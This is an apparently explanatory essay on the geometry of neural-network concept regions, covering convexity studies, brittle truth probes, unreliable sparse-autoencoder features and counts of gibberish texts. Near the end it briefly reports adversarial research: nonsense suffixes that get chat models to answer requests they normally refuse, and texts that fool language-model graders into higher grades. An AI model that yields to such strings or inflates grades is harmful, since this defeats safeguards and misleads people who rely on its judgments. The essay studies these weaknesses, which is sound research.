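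CLIP's regions can also overlap. If the vectors of two descriptions are at right angles, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each and lies in both cones. The same piece of static could therefore match both "a photo of a bedroom" and the string of random letters. Because CLIP's regions can overlap, the limit on the average size of a classifier's regions does not apply to them.

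### Convex regions

A cone of this kind is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts are convex regions in a mental space with dimensions such as colour, size and shape. If two shades are red, for example, every shade between them should be red too. In *Spaces in the Brain* (2016), Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe convexity as a remarkably regular property of categories such as colours, tastes and vowels, and argue that it makes categories easier to learn and communicate.

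Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether the classes of trained networks are convex as well. They used two tests at each layer:

- For Euclidean convexity, they took two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations. They ran the rest of the network from each point and counted how many points got the same class.
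- For graph convexity, they linked each input's activations to those of its ten nearest neighbours. They then found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class, and counted how many of the points along the way belonged to that class. This test follows the curved shape of the data.

The researchers applied both to five networks, which classified photographs into 1,000 classes, wrist-sensor recordings into four levels of physical activity, speech recordings into ten digits, newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and images of blood cells into eight types. They examined each network after it had learned from unlabelled data, and again after fine-tuning (further training with labels).

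With C classes, random labels give a graph score of about 1/C, or 0.1 per cent for the photographs and 25 per cent for physical activity. All the real scores were well above this baseline, and fine-tuning generally raised them. Before fine-tuning, Euclidean convexity in the physical activity network already rose from about 80 per cent in the first layer to 100 per cent in the last.

Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, as saying that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn". In the last layer, however, it follows from the arithmetic, as Tětková and colleagues prove. The class scores there are linear functions of the activations z. If class k has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score everywhere on the line between them. The same is true of a region with a confidence threshold,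 because

1/p_k(z) = exp(z₁ − z_k) + … + exp(z_K − z_k),

where z₁ to z_K are now the class scores. Each term is a convex function of the activations, so the sum is too, and the set where it stays below 1/τ is a convex region.

Convexity in the last layer is therefore compatible with any amount of misalignment. The "cat" region of a standard network is convex there, although nearly all the images that the searches found mapping to it look like static. This convexity also does not carry over to the input space. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work by Fawzi and colleagues, who described the regions in input space as connected but not convex.

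Convexity is not guaranteed in earlier layers, so results there are more informative. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier to recognise afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. The supplement to the 2025 journal version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* gives a correlation of 0.265 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Convexity had almost no correlation with three estimates of a class's intrinsic dimension (between −0.07 and 0.09), so it seems to be a separate property from the one the 2026 preprint measures.

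In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) measured how well vision transformers agree with people about which of three items is the odd one out. They found that this agreement correlates with the convexity of the models' concept regions.

Both convexity tests start from ordinary data, so they examine only the part of a region between familiar inputs. Some points on the line between two sets of activations may not correspond to any input. One could extend the test by drawing the line from a cat photograph to static that the network classifies as "cat" with high confidence. If the line left the region in the middle layers, the network would be representing the two kinds of "cat" separately until late in its computation.

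### Concept labels on directions

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's activations represent, often attach a human concept to a direction in activation space. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To detect true statements, for instance, it learns weights w and an offset b such that

w · z + b > 0

when the activations z come from a true statement. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active "features", chosen from a large dictionary. In the basic design a feature is active when an expression of the same form is positive. Researchers then name the feature after the texts that activate it most strongly.

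A linear probe applies the label to everything on one side of a flat boundary, a much larger region of activation space than CLIP's narrow cones. Ordinary data covers only a small part of that region. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations at some layer, but the texts used to train a probe vary in only 50 directions. Adding any combination of the other 4,046 directions to w changes w · z by the same amount for every training text, and b can cancel the change. Infinitely many probes therefore give identical answers on the training texts and different answers elsewhere. Accuracy on similar texts can't show which of them matches the human concept.

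Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured how well truth probes cope with unusual wording in ten language models. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. To measure how unusual the results were, they used perplexity,

exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely pieces.

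On simple statements in their original form, a probe for one of the Llama models almost always ranked a true statement above a false one, scoring at least 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for a linear probe, −0.46 for a non-linear one, and −0.64 when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true. For a non-linear probe on exam questions from many subjects, the slope was −1.76. These slopes are useful mainly for comparison with one another. Scores also fell among questions that the model answered correctly, and larger models were no more robust.

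Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't come only from a probe that learned the wrong direction on ordinary text. The activations for true and false statements also became harder to tell apart.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions. The probes failed under negation and on questions from a different collection, but a change of register, such as from formal to informal language, left the truth direction largely intact. A change of collection also hurt probes that estimate how well a language learner writes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports an average agreement score of 0.587 on texts like those in training, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human grades, and a 37.9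 per cent drop in performance on other collections. The probes apparently relied partly on the language and topic of the texts.

The same doubt applies to the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They inserted a few of the words that activated each feature most strongly, such as "wait" or "but", into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became active. They counted the strongest effect from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely, but they also required the effect to be statistically significant.

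For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were texts that activated the feature without containing reasoning and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed all the tests. The labels therefore did not fit the regions, which included text that people would not call reasoning and excluded text that they would.

Ma and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which the activations for reasoning combine a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with a part that varies with the wording and spreads over many directions. Sparse autoencoders are often trained with a penalty that shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. If the cue has size 1 and the penalty removes 0.2, the cue keeps four fifths of its size. If the varying part also has size 1 but spreads over 100 directions, each coordinate is typically only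 0.1. By their theorem, at most 5.4 per cent of the varying part's squared size then survives, and less than 0.01 per cent survives if it spreads over 400 directions. The resulting feature responds to the cue and loses most of what people mean by reasoning. The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers use it to motivate their tests rather than to describe real training.

Unusual text can also activate too many features at once. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), adding more typos to exam questions raised the number of active features and lowered the models' scores. Some of these weaknesses may be avoidable. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced words during training to stop features from depending on words that usually occur together. This narrowed the gap between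 ordinary and unusual inputs.

The text in these experiments is still largely readable despite its typos and odd word order, so the results show only how reliable the labels are for text that differs slightly from ordinary language. Estimating how much of a labelled region consists of inputs that people would reject would take a search like the one Salvatore and colleagues ran on images.

### Counting texts instead of measuring volume

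A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, or word pieces, from a fixed vocabulary. Texts are separate points with no volume, but one can count them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, the number of sequences of length 20 is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

Only a tiny fraction of possible 20-piece sequences make sense. If about 20 word pieces could sensibly come next at each step, 20²⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁶, would make sense. That is one in 10⁶⁸ of all possible sequences.

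Salvatore and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to language. They conjecture that for any given next word piece, exponentially many gibberish sequences probably lead to it with high probability. They did not test this.

Part of the conjecture follows almost from arithmetic alone. Every sequence has a most likely next piece, so each of the 50,000 pieces is the most likely one for an average of about 2 × 10⁸⁹ of the 10⁹⁴ sequences. Nearly all of those must be gibberish, since only 10²⁶ sequences are sensible. The most likely piece may still have a low probability, because a model could respond to gibberish by giving thousands of pieces a small probability each. But even if only one sequence in 10⁶⁰ made a particular piece highly probable, there would be 10³⁴ such sequences, far more than the 10²⁶ sensible ones. The conjecture could therefore easily be true of a model that almost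 never gives a confident answer to random gibberish.

Many of these sequences might not be misaligned. For example, about 3 × 10⁷⁰ sequences consist of 15 random word pieces followed by "The capital of France is". A model unaffected by the random pieces will continue all of them with "Paris", as would most people. Like a cat photograph surrounded by static, such a text is mostly noise but still has a clear meaning. A fair test would count only the sequences for which people see no reason to expect the next piece.

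Models sometimes treat nonsense as meaningful. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues deleted words from the inputs to language systems until the rest no longer made sense to people, and reported that the systems often still gave their original answer with high confidence. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding strings of apparent nonsense to a request could make chat models answer it when they would normally refuse. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Yamamura and Ganguli fooled language models used as graders into giving better grades.

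These studies show that a deliberate search can find such texts, but not how many there are. Some of the strings that Zou and colleagues found also worked on models they had not used in the search. As with images, the large number of strings each model accepts is unlikely to explain this by itself. Closeness is also harder to apply to text, because a reader can see every changed word piece but may not notice a small change to every pixel.

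Stanislav Fort, who co-wrote the 2026 preprint, had earlier proposed a different geometric explanation that covers both images and text. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), he attacked language models by changing their activations directly. The amount of output he could control grew in proportion to the number of input dimensions he controlled. Attacks on activations and on word pieces were also similarly strong after he adjusted for their different numbers of dimensions. He took these results as support for the theory that models are vulnerable because their inputs have many more dimensions than their outputs.

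A CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits to store, and a choice among ten classes takes 3.3. Twenty word pieces take about 312 bits, and the choice of the next piece takes 15.6, so the mismatch between input and output is much smaller for a short text. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, which gives an attacker far more possible values to choose from than a single word piece does. The attacker can also reach activations that no text produces, so a successful attack on activations does not imply that a matching text exists.

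The 2026 preprint replaced this explanation with one based on the dimension of the concept region. A standard CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one both turn 3,072 numbers into ten probabilities, so the mismatch in size between input and output cannot explain why the adversarially trained network resists attacks much better.
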